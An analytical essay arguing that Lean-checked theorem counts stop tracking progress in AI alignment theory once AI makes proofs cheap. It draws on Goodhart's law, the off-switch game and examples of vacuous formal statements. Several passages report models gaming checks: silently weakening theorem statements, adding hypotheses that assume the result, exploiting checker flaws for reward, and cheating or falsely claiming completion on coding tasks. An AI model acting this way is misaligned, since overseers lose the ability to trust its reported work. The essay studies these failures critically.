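# Counting Proved Theorems as a Measure of Progress in Alignment Theory

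## Alignment theory, formal proofs and what is being counted

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend, including in situations nobody tested. Most work on it is experimental. Researchers train a model, look for bad behaviour and try to remove it. Alignment theory is the smaller, mathematical part of the field. Theorists precisely define properties such as honesty, or willingness to accept shutdown, and try to prove under what conditions an AI system would have them. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a nonprofit that does this kind of work, argues that testing finds failures but cannot establish that an important class of failure is absent. A proof can establish this, within the limits of its definitions and assumptions. Impossibility proofs are also useful because they can show researchers which problems they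 have to restate.

The field wants theorems about debate, learning and shutdown. In *debate*, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, two systems argue against each other before a weaker judge. Theorists would like to prove that honesty is the winning strategy. For one variant, prover-estimator debate, they have a guarantee of honest behaviour in all but a small fraction ε of cases, according to AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute. The same agenda includes requests for results in learning theory, the mathematics of how far what a system learns from some examples carries over to others. One such result would be an upper bound on how fast a model loses its safety training when its developer continues to train it. On shutdown, Roth's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, a graduate course at the University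 of Pennsylvania, includes the *off-switch game*, a model of when a machine does best by leaving a person free to turn it off.

### From a question to a checked proof

The off-switch game formalizes the question of whether a machine whose goal is to serve a person has any reason to let that person switch it off. Let U be the benefit to the person of the machine's planned action (negative if the action would do harm), and let shutdown count as 0. The machine has only a probability distribution over U, but the person knows U and stops the action exactly when U is below zero. If the machine acts without waiting for the person, the expected benefit is E[U], the average of U. If it shuts itself down, the benefit is 0. If it waits for the person's decision, the expected benefit is E[max(U, 0)], because the person blocks every harmful action.

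The statement to prove is then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

or in words, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. The proof takes one line. Whatever value U has, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0, and averaging preserves the order. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, shutdown 0, and waiting 6.

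A proof on paper is then ready for a referee to read, but a formal proof needs two more steps. First, someone rewrites the definitions and the claim in the language of a *proof assistant*, a program that checks every step of a proof written in that language. The rewritten claim is called the *formal statement*. Someone then writes the proof in the same language, and the program either accepts it or reports an error. The most popular proof assistant among mathematicians is Lean. Leo de Moura introduced it at Microsoft in 2013 (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean users share a library, Mathlib, with nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, so anyone formalizing the inequality above could use its definitions of probability distributions and averages.

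### What the check certifies

When Lean accepts a proof, it certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement. It does not check whether the question was well chosen, whether the definitions are suitable, whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, or whether the result matters to anyone. Checking the off-switch proof would confirm the inequality, but it would not show whether real people know U or whether any real AI system weighs its options by averages.

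Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and that Lean accepts as well-formed. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. This error would come to light because nobody could prove the statement. An error that made the statement easier to prove would not be exposed this way.

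This leaves the program to check the proof and a person to check the statement being proved. *Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) recommends this division of labour as a way for people to supervise AI reasoning at scale. Checking the statement is far less work than reading the whole proof, but a mistake there does the most damage, since in Miranda's view a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

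The most spectacular trial of this arrangement came in November 2026. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it a day later on four grounds:

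1. The formal statement is the one in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs compared the theorem that Alpöge proved with Mathlib's statement and found them identical.
4. Several independent checkers accepted the proof itself.

Half of that list concerns the statement. For the mechanical part, Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the headline theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no other unproved assumption was added.

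Alignment theorists seldom start with an agreed statement to prove. The Riemann hypothesis had an agreed wording for well over a century, and a vetted formal statement before it was proved. There is no agreed wording for "honest answer", so people have more work to do in formulating what should be proved.

Errors in the checkers are a smaller but real worry. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found during 2026 in Lean's kernel (the small core that every proof has to pass) and in other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He responded to the bugs by writing a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, and this checker was among those that accepted Alpöge's code.

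### Machine proving at the end of 2026

Until recently, people wrote formal proofs by hand. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. *Autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into formal statements and proofs, has removed most of that labour, and Hales says it became practical in 2026. In September, Anthropic announced that one of its models had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. Xena's *FLT* (2026) noted that this completed a list of 100 formalization challenges that had served as a benchmark for 20 years.

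*NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "autoformalization." In the first, people have already fixed a correct formal statement, and the machine only has to produce a proof of it that Lean accepts. In the second, which is much harder, the machine has to translate an entire text, including its definitions and arguments, without changing its meaning. A machine can do the first without confirming the argument on paper. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

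Machines now find proofs as well as translating them, and progress has been faster than most predictions. In May 2026, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported an agent that resolved 9 of 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. That summer, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* still described the open Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar award, as out of reach for AI. OpenAI announced its solution to one of them, Navier–Stokes, on 8 September. It released hundreds of further results in October, and later that month claimed three more, including a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory that it has withheld while a committee of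 physicists examines it. The Riemann hypothesis followed, although superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) had put the chance of another Millennium problem being solved by the end of the year at 10%, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

A proof can be formally certified before mathematicians accept or understand it. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved because its prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Understanding the proof may also take time. Claude's attempts to write it out for human readers came to over 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to share them, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.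 Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since released a draft explanation of the methods. The post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven specialists in formal proof, calls AI remarkably good at proving theorems but warns that a rush to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage.

### Who counts theorems, and why

A *theorem count* is the number of proved results, papers or solved problems that a person, group or system reports as output. Sources can count the same work differently. For OpenAI's October release, Xena reports 722 papers, Understanding AI reports 706 results and Quanta Magazine reports 377 results.

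The theorem count is a *proxy*, a quantity people measure because what they care about is harder to measure. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people or machines optimise for it. For example, schools that depend on exam results teach to the exam. In alignment theory the target is *bearing*, the difference a theorem makes to what people can do or rule out when working on a stated alignment problem. The off-switch inequality has some bearing if it gives engineers a reason to build machines that stay uncertain about what people want. A hundred variants of it would add a hundred to the count but quite possibly would not help engineers any further.

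AI laboratories have an obvious motive to count. They want to show that their models are improving, and a solved problem makes news. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes firms investing in pure mathematics as a benchmark for reasoning, and OpenAI timing a proof in graph theory to the full public release of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers in search of posts feel an older version of the same pull. The writer of *Slopocalypse*, a blog post hostile to OpenAI's October release, complains that mathematicians earn credit by solving open problems although this is a proxy for new understanding, and suspects OpenAI of exploiting that weakness. Funders, for their part, must compare grants whose proofs they often cannot read, and a number fits easily into a grant report. (That is an inference from the job they have to do, not a finding about any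 particular funder.)

Developers can also train a model to raise the count. Lean checks proofs automatically, so its result is a convenient reward for reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour was rewarded. If the reward depends only on whether Lean accepts the proof, a model gets as much reward for proving a distorted statement as for proving the intended one. Bastounis and colleagues warn that an AI system could very easily change the meaning of a translation to get it past the check.

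### Where the evidence comes from

Nearly all the direct evidence on mass-produced proofs comes from mathematics rather than alignment theory. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes the closest case in alignment, which comes from Resolution, an AI safety startup. By the company's own account, its agents formalized the resolution of singularities, a known theorem from algebraic geometry. Singular learning theory, which relates how a model generalizes to the geometry of its training problem, relies on that theorem. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 in model usage and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution reports that it has already used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory. It hopes that a better theory will let people shape how models learn, but this benefit to alignment has not yet been shown.

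Automated alignment research has been measured more reliably outside theory. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception, and score the methods on public benchmarks. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them exist. They contrast these failures with tasks such as scalable oversight, which means supervising systems that people cannot easily judge, where success is much harder to measure. Debate theorems belong to scalable oversight. The record from mathematics is therefore only an analogy for alignment theory, and probably too favorable a one, since mathematicians who list an open problem have usually agreed on what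 it states.

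## Why the count stops tracking progress when proofs become cheap

### When proofs were expensive

Theorem counts used to be a tolerable proxy for progress in mathematics because a proof took a skilled person weeks of work, and sometimes years. Anyone about to spend that long on a statement had a strong reason to consider first whether it was worth proving, so a colleague who saw the finished theorem could infer that someone had considered this.

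In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, divides mathematics into concept-building and problem-solving. Concept-building means finding definitions that make a subject easier to think about, and problem-solving means proving statements. He thinks most of the value lies in the concepts, but mathematicians give jobs and prizes for theorems. This arrangement lasted because people could seldom prove a hard theorem without first inventing a new concept. A solved conjecture was therefore good evidence of a new concept, and everyone could agree on whether somebody had solved it.

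Bessis, for example, became known for proving the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem in his area. The proof depended on a definition from an earlier preprint, which he never submitted to a journal. He considers the definition much the better work. Someone counting his theorems would have credited him for the proof instead of the definition, which does little harm as long as the same person produces both.

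According to Bessis, AI can find a proof without building the concept that would usually come with it. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten research-level questions under the name First Proof to test what AI systems could solve on their own. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who examined the answers, estimated that the systems had solved six to eight of the ten, counting all attempts together. He also noticed that human authors often invent useful objects and terminology while solving such problems, whereas the models mostly went straight to the answer.

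Bessis describes these questions as closer to technical lemmas than to serious papers, so they are weak evidence about hard theorems. In his essay, he also imagines a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a year, a bad scenario that he did not expect to happen exactly as described. Stronger evidence came in November with Alpöge's proof, which was more than eight times as long as the one Bessis imagined. It is too early to know how many reusable concepts mathematicians will get from it.

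Counting theorems misses more of the progress in alignment theory than in mathematics, because finding definitions is a larger share of the work in alignment theory. A good definition of an honest answer would add nothing to the theorem count, even though it might be most of what the field needs on that problem.

### How one man's theorems emptied a field

The worry that counting theorems does damage long predates AI provers. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that mathematicians' purpose is to advance human understanding, not to meet an "abstract production quota" of theorems. He thought the profession's emphasis on credit for theorems slowed mathematics down, and offered his own early career as evidence.

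Thurston started out studying foliations, which divide a space into layers, roughly as pages divide a book. The subject was popular at the time. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces have a foliation, and soon he could prove results faster than he could write them up. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. Mathematicians advised each other to stay out because Thurston was cleaning it out, and graduate students stopped studying it.

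He thought the subject still had good questions, and he blamed two other things. His papers assumed background that few readers had, so newcomers found the key proofs very hard to learn. He had also supposed that other mathematicians wanted answers, but they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed theorems of their own to get credit for.

When Thurston began working on three-dimensional spaces, he did nearly the opposite. He sent notes explaining his way of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he was slow to publish theorems he already knew how to prove. Other people found other proofs, got credit for them and stayed in the field. By his account, the subject thrived even though he published fewer theorems than he could have.

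Thurston's account is one man's recollection of two fields that differed in other ways too, and he had something to defend. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that readers often forget the context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used as an example his work on three-dimensional spaces, for which he never fully published the proof. In their reply, *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn agreed that Thurston had identified real weaknesses in how mathematicians teach and communicate, but complained that he had avoided the reliability of the written record and what they called "truth in advertising". Proof assistants have since gone a long way towards meeting their demand for reliability, but do much less for the problem Thurston described.

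*Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) concludes from the foliations story that mathematicians in general choose problems partly because they feel assured of a "contact of minds" with their audience. If so, a field could lose people whenever proofs arrive faster than anyone can discuss them, whether humans or machines produce them.

By Bessis's account, something similar happened in 2026. Volunteers around Mathlib had spent years formalizing Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Math Inc, a startup, drew on their work, went quiet, and then announced a complete formalization of about 200,000 lines. Someone still had to turn that code into general definitions and lemmas that others can reuse, which the mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls *canonization*. That work is slow and difficult, and Math Inc had already taken the credit. Patrick Massot, an expert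 in formal proof, advised young people to work on less glamorous projects that companies are less likely to destroy.

This applies only partly to alignment, because alignment theorists want more than understanding. If someone proved that a certain way of training models cannot produce a deceptive model, engineers could use the theorem without following the proof, as long as they understood the statement and had reason to believe its assumptions. Bessis accepts this kind of trade for applied mathematics. He would find it rational to spend ten billion dollars of computing on the equations of plasma containment if that brought fusion reactors closer, even if nobody understood the result for a century. But alignment theorists have few results ready to use this way. For now they mostly need people who understand the problems well enough to restate them, and there are few such people to lose.

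### What cheap proofs do to the incentive

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how incentives change. Suppose a theorem that addresses a stated alignment problem (an on-target theorem) takes 2 weeks of work on definitions and 8 weeks of proof. An off-target theorem takes only the 8 weeks of proof, because its author uses whatever definitions are already available. A team has 100 weeks. Then the time needed for a proof falls a hundredfold, from 8 weeks to 0.08, while the definitions for an on-target theorem still take 2 weeks.

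| | Proof takes 8 weeks | Proof takes 0.08 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| On-target theorems in 100 weeks | 10 | about 48 |
| Off-target theorems in 100 weeks | 12.5 | 1,250 |
| Off-target total divided by on-target total | 1.25 | 26 |

If the definitions take time d and the proof takes time p, the ratio in the bottom row is (d + p)/p, or 1 + d/p, which grows without limit as p shrinks toward zero. The on-target total can never exceed 50 in 100 weeks, because each on-target theorem needs two weeks of work on definitions.

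Faster proofs let the on-target team get nearly five times as much done, but they make its count harder for outsiders to interpret. When proofs were slow, a team that reported 10 theorems had worked for at least 80 weeks, and ignoring the target could have raised its total by only a quarter. Professional pride is probably enough to resist that temptation. With faster proofs, a team that reports 48 theorems may have worked for 100 weeks on alignment problems, or for less than four weeks on theorems with no particular target. If a team divides its time equally between the two kinds of work, the speedup reduces the on-target share of its count from 44% to under 4%, even though the team spends its time the same way.

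The factor of 26 depends on the numbers chosen. Off-target theorems also need some thought about definitions, and if that takes one working day per theorem, the factor drops to about 7. A more important assumption is that machines speed up proofs but not the work on definitions. If they also made that work a hundred times faster, the factor would return to 1.25.

So the model depends on whether machines improve at definitions as fast as they do at proofs. Bessis sees a real possibility that they will dominate problem-solving long before they are adequate at building concepts, and when he wrote his essay he put their ability to canonize a proof at barely above zero. That was an informed judgement rather than a measurement, and people have been underestimating AI in mathematics all year. Still, a developer can train an AI on whether Lean accepts a proof, but nobody has an equivalent test for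 whether a definition is the right one.

### Goodhart's law, applied to theorem counts

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its target, and they call for different responses. The paper describes a regulator who cares about a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and who accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M. Here the regulator is a funder, G is how much a group's work bears on alignment problems, and M is the group's theorem count.

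*Regressional* failure requires only an imperfect metric. In the simplest case M equals G plus random noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. Suppose a funder supports the five groups with the most theorems out of a hundred. Some of them do important work, and others work in a subfield where theorems come easily. If bearing and luck vary by the same amount from group to group, and both follow a normal distribution, we should expect a group that is 20 theorems above average to have only 10 theorems' worth of extra bearing. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric avoids this. But the damage is limited, since the funder still does better than by choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone. It calls this the easiest form of failure to beat, because one can estimate how much to discount the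 score.

Discounting does not help with *extremal* failure, in which selection leads into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Suppose a hiring committee finds that, before 2025, theorists with 20 theorems had usually contributed more than theorists with 5. Then someone applies with 2,000. The committee has no data near that number, and the applicant produced those theorems by a process that did not exist when the earlier theorists were working.

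In *causal* failure, the regulator breaks the relationship by intervening. For example, groups with good definitions may once have proved more theorems and also done more useful work. A funder who notices this buys every grantee a proving agent to raise the counts. Counts then rise everywhere, including in groups with poor definitions, so higher counts no longer go with more useful work, even though nobody has cheated. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing grades, which has no effect on what the pupils have learned.

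*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A funder who pays per theorem can expect something similar, such as a group splitting one result into forty lemmas and reporting each as a theorem. Rewarding a model when Lean accepts its proofs creates the same incentive.

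Extremal failure is probably the kind honest alignment theorists should worry about most, because it comes with easier proofs even if everyone means well. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how often very large gaps occur. Long tails favour the strong form. In the cost model, the largest possible gap between a team's count and its number of on-target theorems rises from 12.5 to 1,250. The model has no probabilities, so this increase only suggests the strong form. The study of foliations, which lost its researchers as the theorems came in, looks like a case of actual harm.

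### What counts as one theorem

A more basic difficulty is that nobody has fixed the unit being counted. The reported sizes of OpenAI's October release, which range from 377 results to 722 papers, suggest this, and the Equational Theories Project shows it with exact figures.

A *magma* is a set with an operation ∘ that combines any two of its elements into a third. It may obey laws, such as the commutative law x ∘ y = y ∘ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. Each ordered pair of laws raises the question of whether every magma that obeys the first must also obey the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than fifty contributors answered all of them between September 2024 and April 2025, using Lean to check the proofs.

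Only 10,657 (0.13%) of the 8,178,279 true implications, counting each law as implying itself, needed a direct proof. The others follow from two simple rules. If law A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. An implication also stays true if one reverses the order of the operation throughout both laws.

Most of the false implications didn't need separate proofs either. A single magma that obeys some laws and breaks others refutes many implications at once, and 524 small magmas refuted 13,632,566 of the 13,855,357 false ones, or about 98%. The contributors formalized 586,925 refutations in Lean and derived the rest. Perhaps two dozen refutations needed a delicate construction of their own. The hardest took several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

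The project's output could be reported as 22 million theorems or, equally well, as 597,582, the number of positive and negative results that the contributors formalized. A mathematician interested in new ideas might say two dozen, and a funder might count one project. Bolan and colleagues give the figures needed to work out each of these. They left most of the 22 million out of the Lean code because compiling them would have taken too long, so a count of the theorems in their files would partly depend on compile time. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026), a follow-up on associative operations, also started from a minimal set of implications, but then assembled all the positive ones between single laws in Lean. Its method was much the same, but a larger share of the derived results ended up in the code.

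A theorist could easily produce theorems in bulk in alignment theory. Defining 50 safety properties and working out which of them imply which would give 2,450 results, one for each ordered pair. Defining 500 would give 249,500, about a hundred times as many theorems for ten times as many definitions, and most of the pairs would interest nobody.

Counting theorems also favors narrow results over general ones. A theorem about debate might hold for a judge with any error rate. Proving the general version adds one theorem to the count, while proving it separately for each whole-number error rate from 1% to 20% adds twenty. Mathematicians normally prefer the general version because it explains all the others.

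### Which parts of research a proof settles

The count may capture only part of what alignment theorists do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, between crisp and fuzzy tasks, that helps identify which part. *Crisp* tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer is correct. *Fuzzy* tasks lack such criteria. Some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but the paper is concerned with those where human judgement is systematically wrong.

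Alignment research arguably involves many judgments that are hard to check. Researchers cannot put a powerful system into a dangerous situation to see whether it misbehaves, so they study something measurable and judge what it implies. They also have to decide which research directions deserve resources and combine many uncertain results into one estimate of how safe a system is. If developers train AI agents on human approval of such work, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones people do not notice. Most sciences eventually correct such errors through further work, but in alignment, an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

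Finding a proof of a fixed statement is a crisp task, and people can hand it to machines with some confidence. Choosing the statement, saying what it implies for a real system, and weighing it together with other theorems are still fuzzy tasks. The theorem count goes up when somebody completes the crisp task, however well or badly they did the fuzzy ones.

A count misleads most directly when results are combined. Suppose that ten correct theorems each rule out deception by a different route, and that each rests on an assumption with a 20% chance of being false (these numbers are also invented). If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If the theorems share a single assumption, the chance is 20%. In both cases the count is ten, and Lean would accept all ten proofs. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example with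 ten papers that all depend on the same account of how AI models behave.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. These are "number-go-up" tasks, in which a score measures progress, normal science, and conceptual research. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because people can do little to check it except think about it. He is most hopeful about automating research, such as proofs, that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods. But choosing what to prove is often conceptual, and a funder who judges alignment theory by its theorem count is treating all of it as a number-go-up task.

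Carlsmith also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. With a human colleague, one often has good evidence that the person was trying to do useful research. This helps explain why theorem counts once worked, since the months a researcher spent on a proof were evidence of that effort to be useful. A proof that a machine found overnight may be just as correct, but it comes without that evidence.

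Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about how much the easier work will help with the harder. He thinks automated researchers could do a great deal of empirical work on methods of supervision, which would make conceptual research easier to check. Bowkis and colleagues object that one cannot confirm that skill on easy tasks carries over to hard ones without a way to evaluate the hard ones. They also doubt that existing methods of supervision can handle correlated evidence. Even on Carlsmith's more hopeful view, some theorems matter far more than others. A theorem that made debate work better as a method of supervision could improve the checking of much later research, but it would add only one to the count.

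### The case for theorems

Theorems are still worth wanting, mainly because a checked proof is much harder to fake than prose, and AI systems now produce persuasive prose in any quantity. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The same problem arose in mathematics with First Proof, where AI systems and the people supervising them produced many wrong solutions along with the right ones. Litt reports that OpenAI did not know which of its own solutions were correct, and outside mathematicians had to help sort them out. Complete Lean proofs of the right statements would have saved those mathematicians much of that work, but Litt found only one credible formalized solution.

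Some of the wrong solutions came with a claim that they had passed Lean. Running the check oneself, and checking what else the proof relies on, protects against such false claims. Contributors to the Equational Theories Project ran another program to check that no proof used axioms outside a small trusted set, partly to guard against AI-generated proofs that exploited a loophole.

Theorems have a second advantage: trying to prove something exposes assumptions that nobody had noticed. In the magma project, for example, there are at least 820 pairs of laws for which the implication holds for all finite magmas but fails for some infinite one. Someone reasoning informally with finite tables in mind could easily have claimed that it holds for all magmas, whereas a formal statement has to specify which magmas it covers.

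The off-switch game shows how this works for alignment. The one-line proof that waiting is never worse depends on the person knowing whether the action is harmful. Suppose instead that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. In the earlier example, with a 60% chance of 10 units of good and a 40% chance of 10 units of harm, waiting is now worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e.

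Acting at once is still worth 2, so waiting is better only while the overseer's error rate, e, is below 40%. Above that, the machine does better by ignoring the overseer. A theorist who tries to prove the inequality for fallible people will quickly discover this limit, but someone writing in general terms about deferring to humans might miss it.

People get this benefit only if they read the assumptions. Someone who spent weeks on a proof could hardly avoid reading them, but when a machine writes both the hypotheses and the proof, an assumption can be explicit in the code without anyone having read it. However, machines are also good at finding counterexamples, and a theorist may learn more from having a vague claim refuted within an hour than from a proof.

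These are good reasons to ask for a checked proof wherever someone claims a mathematical guarantee, and to be suspicious of a research programme that promises guarantees but has no theorems, but they don't justify measuring progress by counting theorems. In the cost model, all 1,250 off-target theorems could have correct proofs and explicit assumptions. The theorist who failed to prove the off-switch inequality for fallible people, and found the 40% limit instead, would have learned something that matters to anyone designing a shutdown procedure, yet the count would rise by one at most.

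## Checking that the proved statement is not true for trivial reasons

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts any valid proof of a goal from its hypotheses, including one that works only because of a mistake in how the statement was written. A mathematician who notices such a mistake usually corrects it, because she wants to prove the theorem she intended. A model rewarded for accepted proofs has no such incentive, and exploiting the mistake is usually much easier than proving a hard theorem.

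A model that writes the statement as well as the proof can introduce the error itself. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for proving open problems, reports that models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption or restricted the domain, and then presented the result as a proof of the original claim. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behavior when Claude translated proofs about numerical algorithms into Lean. Without explicit rules about acceptable statements, Claude aimed only for code that compiled, and it sometimes added a hypothesis to the theorem that assumed an inequality it should have proved.

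The team then gave its agents written rules, including "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem" (`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof). The rules helped. OpenAI's Codex at first replaced a theorem about functions of several variables with the one-variable version, but after a reminder it left the full theorem unproved. But people still had to read the statements. In a proof about rounding errors, Claude needed six attempts and repeated correction to get the theorem right.

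Models can also exploit flaws in the software that checks proofs. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a training run in which the pass rate rose sharply because the model did this, until the developers fixed the reward.

### How a statement becomes trivial

A *vacuous theorem* holds only because nothing satisfies its hypotheses. A prover can prove it by deriving a contradiction from those hypotheses, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) gives an example from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. The problem, from the 2011 olympiad shortlist, concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b that repeats with minimal period N. The Lean version ruled out every smaller period, including zero. Shifting a word by zero places never changes it, so zero is a period of every word, and no word satisfied the hypotheses. A model proved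 the Lean statement by deriving the contradiction, without doing any combinatorics. The statement has since been corrected in CombiBench.

Swapping two quantifiers can be just as damaging. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem, that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (For real numbers, compact means closed and bounded.) They give three Lean versions, all of which Lean accepts as well-formed. Written out for a compact set K and a function f that is continuous on K, they are:

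| Version | Statement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | If K is not empty, there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | Faithful |
| B | There is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K. | False when K is empty |
| C | If K is not empty, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x). | Trivially true |

In version C, x may depend on y, so the proof can take x = y and use f(y) ≤ f(y), without continuity or compactness. Version B is a less dangerous mistake because nobody could prove it, as with the false Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Version C would enter a library as a proved theorem, and people could cite it as the extreme value theorem.

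Version B fails because an empty set contains no x. A claim that starts with "for every", by contrast, is true when its domain is empty, because there can be no counterexample. For instance, it is a theorem that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square. Likewise, a guarantee about every model that passes a certain audit is true if no model could pass it.

A definition can also already contain the conclusion. *Lean-GAP* (2026), a dataset of graduate algebra problems, lists eleven suspicious patterns in machine-written statements. In the crudest, the theorem's conclusion is `True`. A reader is more likely to miss the pattern in which the model defines the central concept as `True`, because the fault is in the definition and the theorem itself looks normal. DeepSeek-R1 tended to use `True` as the conclusion, while GPT-5 tended to write statements that some object exists, with no condition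 on the object.

Claude's rounding-error proof contained a less obvious case. The theorem bounds the error when a computer adds many numbers in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on. Claude defined an abstract structure for this procedure and included the formula for the accumulated error in the definition, although deriving that formula was a main step in the written proof. Anyone applying the theorem to a real program would first have had to prove that step.

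Lean's conventions for undefined values are a fifth source of trouble. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so dividing by zero returns 0, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. Lean users call these *junk values*. In a community chat, Srinivas and Commelin (2023) discuss the statement 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0, which Lean proves by calculation even though 12³ is 1,728 and 10³ + 9³ is 1,729.

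The conventions are consistent. Wayne notes in *divide by zero* that many theorem provers define 1/0 as 0. In *37*, another chat thread, Buzzard (2020) complains that computer scientists insist on this for convenience. But Doll, Gouezel and colleagues (2023) explain that mathematicians benefit too. The rule (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds even for c = 0, so nobody has to prove that c is nonzero before using it. Similarly, Lean's library sets the integral of a function to 0 if it is not well defined, so a standard formula for changing variables holds without a check that the integral exists.

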